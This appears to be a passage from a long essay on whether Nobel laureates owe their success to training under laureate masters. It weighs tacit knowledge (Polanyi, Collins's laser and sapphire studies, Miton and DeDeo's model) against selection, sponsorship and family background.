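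Krebs's description of Warburg's institute leaves room for another explanation, that apprentices also learned from the other scientists around them. Warburg's group shared a building with Otto Meyerhof's, and the two were in close contact. The young people there included Severo Ochoa and Fritz Lipmann, who both became laureates, and Karl Lohmann, who discovered ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner, Fritz Haber and Michael Polanyi worked a few hundred metres away and came to the weekly colloquia. Polanyi, then a chemist, later became the best-known theorist of tacit knowledge. Krebs said that students learn as much from one another as from their professors, and that he had done so himself. The biologist Jacques Monod, whom Krebs also quotes, was similarly struck by a whole department at the California Institute of Technology, where people constantly exchanged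 bold speculation and hard criticism.

If Krebs was right about his fellow students, people who "trained under Warburg" learned partly from others around them. Warburg mattered because he attracted some of those people, but an equally able biochemist working alone in a provincial town could not have offered the same education. Roger Kornberg, who won the chemistry prize in 2006, likewise recommends learning from contemporaries by watching how they tackle a problem.

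Krebs was speaking at the opening of a university department, and he also used much of the talk to argue that British universities gave young scientists far too little time for research. Eight of the 18 British laureates since 1950 on his list had been working outside the universities. Seven of those were in units of the Medical Research Council, which had less than 5 per cent of the universities' funds and employed perhaps a tenth as many scientists. Its researchers, unlike most academics, could spend nearly all their time on research.

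The figures don't distinguish the effect of having time for research from the effect of colleagues, because Perutz, John Kendrew and Francis Crick all worked in the same unit at Cambridge. But an apprenticeship like the one in Berlin also provides years free of teaching and administration, which a grateful apprentice may not think to mention.

### De Duve's craft

In *Choose your mentors well*, a recollection he recorded in 2005, the Belgian biochemist Christian de Duve counted four laureates among the people he had worked with: Hugo Theorell, Carl and Gerty Cori, and Earl Sutherland. Two of his other mentors had also worked with laureates. Theorell had three laureates among his pupils and the Coris had six, and de Duve was in both groups. Sutherland was also one of the Coris' six, so he was both de Duve's master and his fellow apprentice.

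De Duve compared research to a medieval craft, which people learned from a master and not from books. He thought a scientist without the luck of working with a master might never catch the art at all, but he admitted, "What exactly it consists of, I can't tell you." He may have said this because the knowledge is largely tacit, or because he had noticed a striking pattern in his own career and assumed there must be something behind it. Krebs, Brown, and Merton's laureates, however, could all describe at least part of what they had learned.

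Krebs and de Duve disagreed about whether nepotism played any part in the clustering of prizes. Krebs's answer was an emphatic no, citing the integrity of the Nobel committees and the care they take in their choices. De Duve also thought the committees conscientious, but he was sure that people sometimes tried to influence them, and he suspected that it had happened in a couple of cases. He didn't believe this was the main reason that so many laureates had laureate masters. De Duve's view is more believable, since even honest committees have to rely on what other scientists tell them.

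### Brodie, Axelrod, Snyder and Pert

Robert Kanigel's *Apprentice to Genius* (1986) is a history of one American lineage of scientists who studied drugs and the brain. Bernard Brodie trained Julius Axelrod, who trained Solomon Snyder, who trained Candace Pert. They and many colleagues transformed what scientists knew about the chemistry of the nervous system. Of the four, only Axelrod had won a Nobel Prize when the book appeared, so the lineage adds no one to a count of laureates who trained under laureates.

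All four generations were ready to go straight to the experiment without waiting for the theory to be clear, and they accepted that they would sometimes be wrong. Warburg had learned much the same from Fischer. This lesson is about when to start, unlike Brown's million hoops, which concern when to stop. A laboratory could well have one standard without the other, but if it tried every idea quickly and checked nothing, it would publish a lot of mistakes.

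All four also made much of their progress by using analytical chemistry to find out where substances that affect the nervous system go in the body and what happens to them there. An apprentice who mastered those methods had a powerful tool for a young field, whatever else the master taught.

Techniques matter in other recollections too, although masters are often said to pass on something higher. In a passage that Kurlanda-Witek quotes, Arthur Kornberg recalled that in his first months with Ochoa, in 1946, he learned to separate enzymes and measure them with a spectrophotometer. He called those months the most exciting of his life. The Royal College of Physicians notes that Krebs learned a variety of methods from Warburg and later used them in his own work, although it ranks them below the standards he acquired. Krebs was surely right that many teachers can provide routine skills, but a method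 that only a few laboratories have mastered can give their apprentices a large advantage for a time.

Working habits did not pass down the Brodie line in the same way. In *Science's Mentoring Process*, a review of Kanigel's book, Benfey notes that some of the scientists were workaholics while others kept regular hours. This gives little support to Kekulé's belief that a chemist has to sacrifice sleep. Benfey also notes that some had failed chemistry courses, some were clumsy at the bench, and some worked painstakingly toward a single goal while others took great leaps.

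Several of the four came to research late or by accident. Brodie had dropped out of high school and been a gambler and a boxer. Axelrod was 43 when he received his doctorate. Snyder, a gifted musician as a boy, planned to practise psychiatry, and Pert first wanted to pursue English literature. Anyone choosing apprentices by their school records would have missed at least Brodie and Axelrod, so that kind of selection is less likely to explain this lineage's success, though a master can notice ability that a transcript doesn't record.

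Brodie started the line without having had a famous scientific master, but he had a powerful backer in James Shannon, research director at Goldwater Hospital in New York and later head of the National Institutes of Health. Shannon gave him his start and shaped the institutions where Brodie and his followers worked. Whether Brodie counts as self-made depends on whether a master has to teach or can simply provide a laboratory and an opportunity.

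### Laureates who did without a famous master

Peter Doherty, who shared the medicine prize in 1996, never had a famous mentor. According to *Mentorship*, he is glad he didn't follow someone who would have treated him as the continuation of their own research programme. He still thinks mentors matter, and that they should look after their students and challenge them without handing them everything.

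Fraser Stoddart, who shared the chemistry prize in 2016, trained under a professor who resented anything that young people achieved. Stoddart later mentored more than 500 young scientists and tried to give them the encouragement he had missed.

Zuckerman's count showed that laureates can do without a famous master, but Doherty's remark also points to a possible drawback of having one. A strong master may teach an apprentice to choose important problems but also steer him towards the master's own. Randy Schekman had resolved to learn biochemistry from a master like Arthur Kornberg, and he credited his years in Kornberg's laboratory with giving him a solid foundation. But he also remembered "intense and sometime acrimonious battles" with Kornberg. He eventually left Kornberg's crowded field of DNA enzymes to study transport inside cells, the work that won him the Nobel Prize.

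Masters can also set bad examples. Perutz knew a scientist who threatened to sack a collaborator for wanting to publish a result that supported Perutz's theory instead of the scientist's own. Krebs knew that Warburg was autocratic, touchy and full of prejudices, but he seems to have adopted Warburg's high standards without his temper. If apprentices can choose what to copy from a master, then some of the judgment they later credit to the master was already their own.

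Stoddart's case raises another difficulty. Brown says he learned rigor from a rigorous mentor, while Stoddart says he became encouraging in reaction to a discouraging one. Both may be telling the truth, but if people can explain their virtues equally well by imitation and by reaction, a successful scientist can credit almost any teacher with influencing them.

### Gratitude and hindsight

Many of these recollections come from occasions when people are expected to thank someone, not to give a balanced assessment of a teacher. Benzer told his story in a volume of essays honouring Delbrück. Monod spoke about the California Institute of Technology in his Nobel lecture while explaining what a Rockefeller fellowship had done for him. Jack Steinberger, who won the physics prize in 1988, wrote in his Nobel biography that he owed his greatest gratitude to Fermi.

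The wording can also become standardised. Krebs was impressed that Warburg had described Fischer in practically the same sentence that Liebig had used about Gay-Lussac a hundred years earlier. He took this as confirmation, but it could equally mean that German chemists had a customary way of honouring their teachers, which Warburg could easily have picked up. Krebs's own passage about feeling dwarfed by giants appears in his 1967 talk and again, almost unchanged, in his 1981 memoir, so the memoir is not a second piece of evidence.

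Specific and unflattering details deserve more trust. Schekman mentioned his battles with Kornberg, which politeness didn't require. Steinberger described how Fermi held evening discussions on a wide range of topics and showed the students how to solve problems. Other people who attended could confirm or deny that, but they couldn't check a general tribute to a master's taste in the same way.

Hindsight distorts even an honest memory. A laureate knows which of the master's problems turned out to be important, and can easily forget the ones that led nowhere. Suppose a master chose ten problems in five years and two succeeded. Thirty years later, his apprentice is likely to remember him as someone who always chose the right problem. In notes made in the third year, before anyone knew which problems would succeed, the apprentice might have described him only as someone with a lot of ideas.

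Later interviewers have not solved these problems. For *What Can Extraordinary Researchers Tell Us About Doing Good Research?*, Dörfler and Eden (2019) interviewed 19 laureates, including the economist Kenneth Arrow and the physicist David Gross. They kept the interviews as open as possible so that the laureates could talk about whatever they found important, but Eden admitted that they had no absolute check that what the laureates said matched their real views or their practice. Skuse (2022), in *Hallmarks of a Nobel Career*, writes that attempts to learn from laureates' own testimony what sets them apart from other good researchers "provided little to go on". These attempts established that laureates were highly intelligent, creative, independent and flexible, which is also true of many scientists who never win a prize.

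### The apprentices nobody asked

Almost all of this testimony comes from people who succeeded, which is its most serious gap. Kanigel followed a line in which every generation flourished, and nobody sampled the apprentices who failed. Brodie's preference for quick experiments over theory may have served Axelrod well but led other apprentices through a series of experiments that went nowhere. Those apprentices would hardly appear in a history of a scientific dynasty, nor would one who cut corners in a laboratory too large for its master to supervise properly.

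In the 1967 article, Zuckerman used the matched sample to compare research output, but the interviews were with laureates. No published interviews show what the matched scientists would have said about their own teachers.

A fair comparison would also include everyone else who trained under the same masters in the same years and did not win, as well as scientists who looked equally promising at the start but trained in ordinary laboratories. An interviewer would ask all of them what they had learned, preferably before anyone had won a prize, without first mentioning taste or standards.

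Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the winners say their master taught them to choose important problems, as do 75 per cent of the other apprentices from the same laboratories but only 30 per cent of scientists from ordinary laboratories. Then the famous laboratories probably did teach something unusual. That training could explain why they produced more winners than other laboratories, but not why some of their apprentices won and others didn't, since both groups were about equally likely to report it.

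If the scientists from ordinary laboratories also say it 75 per cent of the time, the lesson is either common to all scientific training or a stock phrase. The remarks in Merton's article would then reveal very little about laureate masters.

The hardest result to interpret would be if 80 per cent of the winners reported the lesson but only 20 per cent of their former colleagues from the same lab did. The winners may have learned something the others missed, or they may have arrived with good taste and later credited the master with it. Success could also have made them remember the lab more fondly.

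Interviews alone could not distinguish between these possibilities, so the comparison would also have to include records of what people did at the time. Laboratory notebooks record which problems an apprentice proposed in the first year and in the fourth, and drafts show which papers went unpublished. Letters show when a mentor gave advice. For example, a list of Benzer's publications would show how many papers he wrote before and after Delbrück's request to Benzer's wife.

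## How standards that nobody writes down could be passed on

Christian de Duve was sure that scientists pick up the art of research from a master, but he couldn't say what the art was. If he was right, and the art can't be put into words, it is hard to see how anyone learns it. The master can't explain his standards, and the apprentice can't simply copy them, because he doesn't yet know which of the master's habits reflect them.

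Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge*, give two reasons why skills are hard to copy. Some parts of a skill matter only in rare situations, so a student may never see them. If a physicist abandons a failing project only once every six years, most of her students will never see how she makes that decision. Beginners also need some of the knowledge already to tell what is relevant. An apprentice who sees a great chemist smoke, work late and throw away half his results has to guess which of these habits to imitate.

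### Imitation on trust

Michael Polanyi, the chemist who went to the same Berlin colloquia as Hans Krebs, gave the classic answer in his book *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He observed that skilled people follow rules "not known as such" to them (quoted in *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). They can state some rules, but Polanyi regarded these as maxims, which help only people who already have some practical grasp of the art. "Try to break your result before you publish it" is good advice, but a beginner who follows it still doesn't know when she has tried hard enough. An essay in Front Porch Republic concludes that beginners have to learn by doing, and raises the question of how they can do what they don't yet know how to do.

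Polanyi thought apprentices learn unwritten standards by submitting to a master's authority. In a passage quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he wrote that an apprentice follows the master because he trusts the master's methods, even when he cannot analyse why they work. By watching and imitating, the apprentice unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some that the master doesn't know he follows. Polanyi thought only someone who imitates the master uncritically to that extent can absorb these rules.

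If that is the only way to learn an art, its survival depends on each generation passing it to the next. Polanyi claimed that an art nobody practises for a generation is lost altogether. He worried about mathematics for the same reason, and Schreiber's *Michael Polanyi* quotes his warning that the community of mathematicians was highly vulnerable and, "once broken, impossible to restore".

Violin makers may have lost some of Antonio Stradivari's art after he died in 1737, but it is uncertain how much of that loss an audience can hear. According to *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri*, leading violinists still prefer antique instruments from Cremona, his town, and two centuries of research have produced little agreement on what makes them special. But listeners who didn't know which instrument they were hearing preferred Stradivari's violins to modern ones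 in recordings but not in live performances.

Polanyi's account doesn't explain the hardest part of the puzzle, which is how unconscious imitation separates the rules of the art from the master's other habits. An apprentice who really suspended criticism would also absorb the bad rules, yet Krebs apparently adopted Otto Warburg's standards without his temper.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

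Shapin writes in *An Example of the Good Life* that Polanyi "lives on in the footnotes". The sociologist Harry Collins used Polanyi's idea to study whether laboratory scientists could reproduce one another's work from written accounts.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. The laser suited his study because success was easy to recognise. At atmospheric pressure an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc, and many physicists had thought the design impossible. A Canadian defence laboratory built one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

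Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

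Secrecy accounts for part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. University researchers who feared competition answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about.

But the experts also left things out because they didn't know what mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only because of his previous experience, that a colleague's laser depended on the inductance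 of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it failed and they couldn't tell why.

Collins chose a field that was likely to favour his argument, because it was experimental and so new that hardly anyone could have learned its tricks as a student. He did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published accounts alone, and the literature later improved. One article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

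### How long to doubt a measurement

The laser study is about getting a machine to work. Collins's later study comes closer to what the laureates called standards, because it includes a lesson about when to believe a result.

The quality factor of a material, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, and a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. For about 20 years no Western laboratory could match them. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University finally did.

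The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and time the decay with a laser. If energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the measured Q is too low. In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

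They said the main thing they had learned was patience. Before meeting Checkhov, they would have done several runs in a morning and accepted the Q if it came out the same each time. He spent days changing the set-up by tiny amounts before he believed such a number. If a methods section had only included an instruction to repeat the measurement carefully, readers would not have known to distrust a consistent result for days.

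The Glasgow physicists also learned how to grease the thread. The Russians had published that a fatty film between thread and crystal mattered, and had suggested pork fat, but no one has words for the right amount. Checkhov sometimes greased the silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had skin grease that worked better than others', and they recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

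The Glasgow group trusted the Russian figures before they had any success of their own, much as Polanyi had described. A few days in Moscow convinced them because of the care they saw there, although nobody had shown them a high reading. They still believed the figures after three weeks of failure with a crystal Checkhov had left them, and even after he admitted that the crystal was not as good as he had said. Collins notes that a similar sequence would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim. The group's trust was more reasonable than that comparison suggests, because the experiment can easily lose energy by accident but can hardly gain any. In an experiment where mistakes produce false successes, the same trust could keep an apprentice working for years on an effect that doesn't exist.

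Most of the unwritten knowledge that passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups could have been written down. For instance, Checkhov saved time by pumping out less air for trial runs and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement, which could have been explained in a sentence. Collins also recognises knowledge that people may never be able to spell out, such as how they form grammatical sentences in their own language. He found no transfer of this kind in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the basic culture of physics. He proposed that scientists publish how many months and failed runs a measurement had taken, which would give readers some idea of the patience Checkhov needed.

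Personal contact wasn't strictly necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, with a different kind of suspension. The contact that helped Glasgow amounted to about three weeks, between people who had already trained for years as physicists. The Glasgow case is good evidence that watching an expert can save a great deal of time, but weaker evidence about what those earlier years had taught them.

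### Correcting four features out of thirty

Collins showed that people pick up standards nobody has explained, and Miton and DeDeo tried to work out how this could happen. In their model, a practice is a long list of features, or facets, each with two possible settings. A rider, for example, can lower or raise her hands at a certain moment, and relax or straighten her back. Some pairs of settings go well together and others feel awkward. These pairwise fits are the model's constraints, and the rider can feel them without being able to describe them.

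Often no combination of features satisfies every constraint. If A should match B, and B should match C, but A and C should differ, every combination violates at least one constraint. A good practice is a compromise that violates few of them. Once a learner has settled into it, changing any one feature feels worse, so she notices and drifts back without needing to understand the whole practice.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how a teacher can use this. Its members differ in how often they repeat experiments, how many papers they publish, and whether they work on important or easy problems. The master insists only on repetition. His student soon finds that this leaves her no time to write many papers. She can build a career on a few papers only if they matter, so she starts looking for important problems, though the master has never told her to. If he had instead insisted on a paper every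 three months, she would have drifted towards quick experiments and easy problems.

The opposite practice is equally stable in the mathematical model, because the constraints concern only whether two features match. Feedback alone therefore can't lead a learner to the master's version. Each feature σᵢ has the value +1 or −1, and the probability that the learner ends up with a particular pattern is

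P = exp(β Σ rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + τ Σ tᵢσᵢ) / Z.

The first sum covers all pairs of features. rᵢⱼ is positive if two features work better in the same state and negative if they work better in opposite states. Miton and DeDeo drew these values at random between −1 and 1. The second sum covers only the features the teacher corrects, and tᵢ is the state she demands. β is the learner's sensitivity to feedback, τ is the strength of the teacher's influence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Patterns that satisfy more of the constraints and the teacher's demands are more probable.

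The teacher chooses her corrections one at a time. She first picks the feature that helps most when she fixes it, then the one that helps most in addition to the first, and so on. She only needs to know whether the student is getting closer to the standard, not every feature of it. The student is nearly indifferent to the constraints at first but gradually becomes more sensitive to them, so the other features adjust to fit the ones the teacher holds in place.

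In a practice with 30 features, correcting four of them led nearly 70 per cent of simulated learners to reproduce all 30. A learner who failed was about as likely to differ from the teacher in 20 features as in three, because her bad habits supported one another. Miton and DeDeo compared these learners with others who copy each feature separately and get about 15 per cent of them wrong. Both groups average about 4.5 mistakes, but nearly all the learners in the second group end up mediocre, and fewer than 1 in 100 copies everything. The averages also imply that learners who fail under tacit teaching get about 15 of the 30 features wrong, about as many as if they had chosen each one at random.

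If research training works this way, most of a master's apprentices should share his standards almost completely, and a minority should have them badly wrong despite similar ability and instruction, with few in between. No data on real learners yet support this prediction. Miton and DeDeo offer anecdotes, such as beginners who juggle two balls by handing one across instead of tossing it, and the cricketer Donald Bradman, who excelled with an unusual technique. Nobel counts can't test the prediction, because so few scientists can win that there would be a few winners and many non-winners even if ability varied smoothly. A proper test would compare many of the apprentices' working habits with their master's and check whether few apprentices fall between close agreement and wide disagreement.

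Research also may not give learners the feedback that the model depends on. A rider with bad posture feels it at once, but a scientist with poor taste in problems can publish for ten years without feeling that anything is wrong. The model is therefore more plausible for standards at the bench than for choosing problems, unless colleagues make the scientist feel the mistake sooner.

In the simulations, colleagues also help preserve a practice. If ten learners vote on which version to teach next, the seven or so who learned the practice correctly usually win, and it can last for many generations. Occasionally a mistaken version wins. It is often worse and harder to teach, so further changes tend to follow quickly, and the original returns only by accident. This is consistent with Polanyi's claim about lost arts, but a simulation result doesn't confirm that claim.

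### Watching, criticism and persistence

A published paper describes the experiment that worked, but an apprentice in an ordinary laboratory also hears which ideas the master dropped and sees how long he persisted with others. Collins adds that the expert needs to watch the newcomer too. An expert doesn't know which of his habits need explaining until he sees someone do the job differently.

Criticism of drafts and proposals can pass on standards that a master cannot put into words. A master who has no general definition of an important problem may still recognise a trivial one when a student proposes it. If he turns down enough of her proposals, she may learn to predict his verdict on the next. Michael Brown's mentor did something similar with a result when he made Brown keep trying to disprove it. The danger is that the student learns to predict her master's preferences, including his fondness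 for his own subject, and mistakes them for a sense of what is important.

Seeing someone succeed at a risky problem changes how a beginner interprets her own failures. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that you would never believe it could work if you didn't already know. A student might give an experiment a 50 per cent chance of being possible and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month. After a year of failure, she should put the chance that it is possible at 22 per cent. A student who has watched her master succeed with something similar might start at 95 per cent, and should still be at 84 per cent after the same year of failure. It could therefore be rational for the first student to give up and the second to continue.

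The second student may still have started too high. She saw the gamble that paid off but knows little about the ones her master lost before she arrived.

### Inheriting poor methods

A student can learn to stop too early the same way the Glasgow group learned to continue. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models what happens when laboratories hand down their methods and the most productive laboratories have the most successors.

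Their simulation has 100 laboratories, and one hypothesis in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, from 1 to 100, that represents how carefully it works. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer investigations. No laboratory cheats or decides to lower its standards. The only new results that can be published are the positive ones. At each step an old laboratory closes, and a highly successful one founds a replacement that inherits its methods with small random changes.

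Their formulas show why effort falls. A laboratory with effort 75 detects 80 per cent of true effects and wrongly reports 5 per cent of false ones. If it tests 1,000 new hypotheses, 100 of them true, it gets 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent of its findings are wrong. A laboratory with effort 15 gets the same 80 true discoveries but 180 false ones, so 69 per cent of its findings are wrong. Because it also works faster, it publishes about two and a half times as many papers in the same period. Its methods therefore spread, and over many generations effort falls towards the minimum.

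Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories check each other's results. They made every replication publishable and set the penalty for a result that failed to replicate at 100 times the value of publishing it. Effort still collapsed, and even making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but some careless ones always escaped detection, and the luckiest of those produced the next generation because they had the highest scores.

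Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real careers also depend on the importance of the research and the respect of colleagues, which may be enough to protect good methods in some fields. Their evidence from actual science only partly supports their model. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Power to detect small effects averaged only 24 per cent and did not improve. This shows that a poor method can survive decades of criticism, but it does not show the decline in methods that the model predicts.

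*Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes another model with a similar result, by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best for themselves by pursuing novel results with small studies that have only 10 to 40 per cent statistical power. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* offers a more hopeful reply. It argues that the decline depends on bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, where people succeed by scoring well on measures they can exploit, and it proposes more open research practices and grants awarded partly by lottery as remedies.

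A master who chooses apprentices by reading their work, and who scraps publishable papers of his own, removes one of those conditions in his laboratory, but his apprentices still have to find jobs elsewhere. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Those hired in 2005 averaged 12.5 publications, and those hired in 2013 averaged 22. An apprentice who has learned to leave her weaker results unpublished must compete with people who published theirs.

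## Selection and sponsorship as rival explanations

A master can pass on standards only to the people he lets into his laboratory. The two main alternatives to training as explanations of their success are selection, or how they came to join the laboratory, and sponsorship, or what the master did for them when they were in contention for prizes.

### How masters and apprentices find each other

In what Zuckerman calls "bilateral associative selection," eminent scientists look for outstanding students and postdocs, while ambitious young scientists look for the leaders of their fields. As *Social stratification in science* recounts her argument, the master then encourages the apprentice to take on big, risky problems. Apprentices whose first results are good get better opportunities and resources, and the master may campaign for them when prizes come within reach. In this account, selection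 comes first, and training and sponsorship follow in the same career.

The search for a master favours students who already know how science works. A student has to realise that the choice matters, find out who the leading masters are, and approach them in the right way, preferably with an introduction. A scientist's child may learn most of this at home. Over half of the laureates in Zuckerman's study had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians, and she thought such families had "socialized" them in the ways of science from an early age.

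That doesn't prove that family contacts got them into the right laboratories, because the same families could have given them an early interest in science, a better school or inherited ability. The pattern isn't unique to laureates either. Bukodi and colleagues cite a study that found tenured and tenure-track American professors were about twice as likely as other people with PhDs to have a parent with a PhD.

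Universities complicate the search further. The six that Merton identified as leading granted 22 per cent of science doctorates but 69 per cent of those earned by future laureates, so their graduates were about eight times as likely to win as other science PhDs. Merton thought that these universities' prestige attracted a disproportionate share of the most promising students. The universities also received far more research money than others.

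A gap that large can make laureate masters look useful even if they have no effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the doctoral students at the six universities work under a laureate, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere, and that within each group a laureate master makes no difference to a student's chances of winning. Across all universities, the laureates' apprentices would still be 3.2 times as likely to win as other students, because so many of them attended the six.

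### Signs of promise in the first five years

Future laureates stand out early in their careers. In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the publication histories of 545 of the 590 scientists who had won a Nobel Prize by 2016. They compared each laureate who began publishing after 1960 with 20 randomly chosen scientists in the same discipline who had started in the same year. In the five years after their first paper, the future laureates published almost twice as many papers as the others. Their rate of hit papers, those in the top 1 per cent of their field and year by citations over ten years, was more than six times as high.

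Some of the laureates had already published their prize-winning work in those five years, but a substantial gap remained when Li and colleagues left them out. So for most laureates, at least, the prize-winning discovery was not a stroke of luck in an otherwise ordinary career.

This does not prove selection, because the five years begin with the first paper, which many scientists publish as doctoral students. A master could already have been choosing their problems and correcting their drafts. Most of the gap in the number of papers also came from joint work. The future laureates wrote hardly any more papers alone than the comparison group did, except in physics, where they averaged 1.73 against 1.07. A student who joins a busy, well-funded laboratory will have more joint papers than an equally able student in a quiet one.

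A famous co-author might also attract citations. Li and colleagues found some evidence that fame alone doesn't do this. The average impact of laureates' papers fell by 11 per cent in the year after they won and recovered within four years. But most laureates were well known before the prize, and many changed topics after it, so the fall is weak evidence about how a famous co-author affects citations to a beginner's paper.

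Li and colleagues chose the comparison scientists from people with long careers and well-kept Google Scholar profiles, so the group was more visible than average. But the researchers did not match the group to the laureates by university, master or earlier promise, so differences in any of these could explain the early gap.

### Crawford's objection and Zuckerman's reply

Elisabeth Crawford thought Zuckerman's approach was mistaken. In 1974 the Nobel Foundation opened the archives on the physics and chemistry prizes to historians, but only for awards at least fifty years old. Crawford used them to study who nominated whom and how the committees decided. She concluded that the laureates were not "a breed set apart" from other leading scientists, and argued that any social difference between winners and non-winners would prove to be a "gradual fading" of one group into the other. She also accused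 Zuckerman of ignoring that the laureates' success depended on the institutions of a particular country and period.

Zuckerman replied when her book was reissued in 1995. She had already conceded much of the first point in the book by discussing the forty-first chair. As Bukodi and colleagues explain, Crawford and Zuckerman agreed that no sharp line in scientific merit separates winners from the rest. Crawford wanted to explain how the committees drew the line. Zuckerman would not have denied that the committees mattered, but she wanted to explain how certain scientists came to be considered.

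Both explanations can be right because they concern different stages. A committee's decision can explain why one of two finalists won, but not why both finalists had trained in the same laboratory.

Laureates look much less exceptional next to other leading scientists than next to ordinary ones. *Do Nobel Laureates Create Prize-Winning Networks?* (Wagner, Horlings and colleagues, 2015) compared 68 laureates in medicine with 68 biomedical scientists who had started publishing at about the same time and had a similar h-index. The average h-index in both groups was 72; a scientist with that score has 72 papers with at least 72 citations each. The laureates averaged fewer papers (222 against 306) but more citations per paper (117 against 90). They had also written 16 per cent of their papers alone, twice the share in the other group.

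Publishing less but being cited more is consistent with leaving weaker results unpublished, as Merton's laureates said they did. But Wagner and colleagues counted citations over whole careers, so their counts may include citations that the prize itself brought to old papers. The differences are also modest, and they fit Crawford's gradual fading fairly well.

### Fellows of the Royal Society

Bukodi and colleagues tested both of Crawford's objections on Fellows of the Royal Society. They had complete records for 1,681 of the 2,112 Fellows in their study, and they defined two groups of especially distinguished Fellows. The first group was the 127 who had won the Society's Royal Medal but no major international award. Only British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and long-term residents are eligible for that medal. The second group was the 82 who had won a Nobel Prize, the Abel Prize or Fields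 Medal in mathematics, or the Copley Medal, the Royal Society's highest award.

If Crawford was right, the social background of these groups should have differed only slightly from that of other Fellows. This was true of the Royal Medal winners. The international winners differed more. Almost half had attended private schools, compared with just over a third of other Fellows, and two-fifths came from higher professional families, compared with about a third.

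Bukodi and colleagues then estimated Fellows' chances of belonging to the international group from their parents' class, their type of school, whether they had been Cambridge undergraduates, and whether they had been Cambridge postgraduates. The model covered 1,290 Fellows educated in Britain and allowed for field and period of birth. Among Cambridge postgraduates, the chance was about 14 per cent for those who had attended private schools and whose parents were higher professionals or managers, and 6 per cent for those who had attended state schools and came from other classes.

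Fellows who came from the top social class but had never studied at Cambridge were the least likely to be in the international group. Bukodi and colleagues found the same pattern for the Royal Medal among people who had not been Cambridge postgraduates, and they suggest that some negative selection may be at work, at least for that medal.

The 14 and 6 per cent figures are less reliable than they look. The model divides Fellows into 16 combinations of class, school and university, so even if it had included all 82 winners, each combination would have averaged only about five. Bukodi and colleagues did no significance tests because they regarded their data as close to the whole population. That is reasonable for describing these Fellows, but a few different decisions by prize committees could have changed the gap between the two figures considerably.

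Still, the result counts against the view that ability alone decides who gets to the top. Everyone in the comparison was good enough to be elected to the Royal Society, and the 14 and 6 per cent are both for people who had done postgraduate work at Cambridge. Bukodi and colleagues doubt that prize committees knew much about candidates' families, so they think the advantage arose earlier in the scientists' careers. Their model can't show whether the advantage came from better masters, because it doesn't include who trained whom. To examine training, they turned to two groups at Cambridge.

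### The physiologists and their families

The first group formed around the Cambridge physiologists Archibald Hill and Edgar Adrian, who studied nerves and muscles and won the medicine prize in 1922 and 1932. Adrian taught Alan Hodgkin, who taught Andrew Huxley. Hodgkin and Huxley shared the prize in 1963.

Many people in this circle were related. Hill married into the Keynes family, which was already connected by marriage to the Darwins, and Adrian's daughter later married Richard Keynes, another physiologist. *Social stratification in science* lists 21 men in the circle, 14 of them sons of other men on the list. All but one went to private schools. A young man in one of these families could meet a future master at a relative's house.

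The number of relatives partly reflects how Bukodi and colleagues drew up the list, since they started from an intermarried group of families and included forerunners and associates. Not every connection helped someone find a master. The marriage of Adrian's daughter, for example, can't have helped Adrian. But the case shows how closely family advantage and scientific training can be tied. Someone who counted only masters and apprentices would credit Hodgkin's laboratory with all of Huxley's advantages, including those he had as the grandson of the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley.

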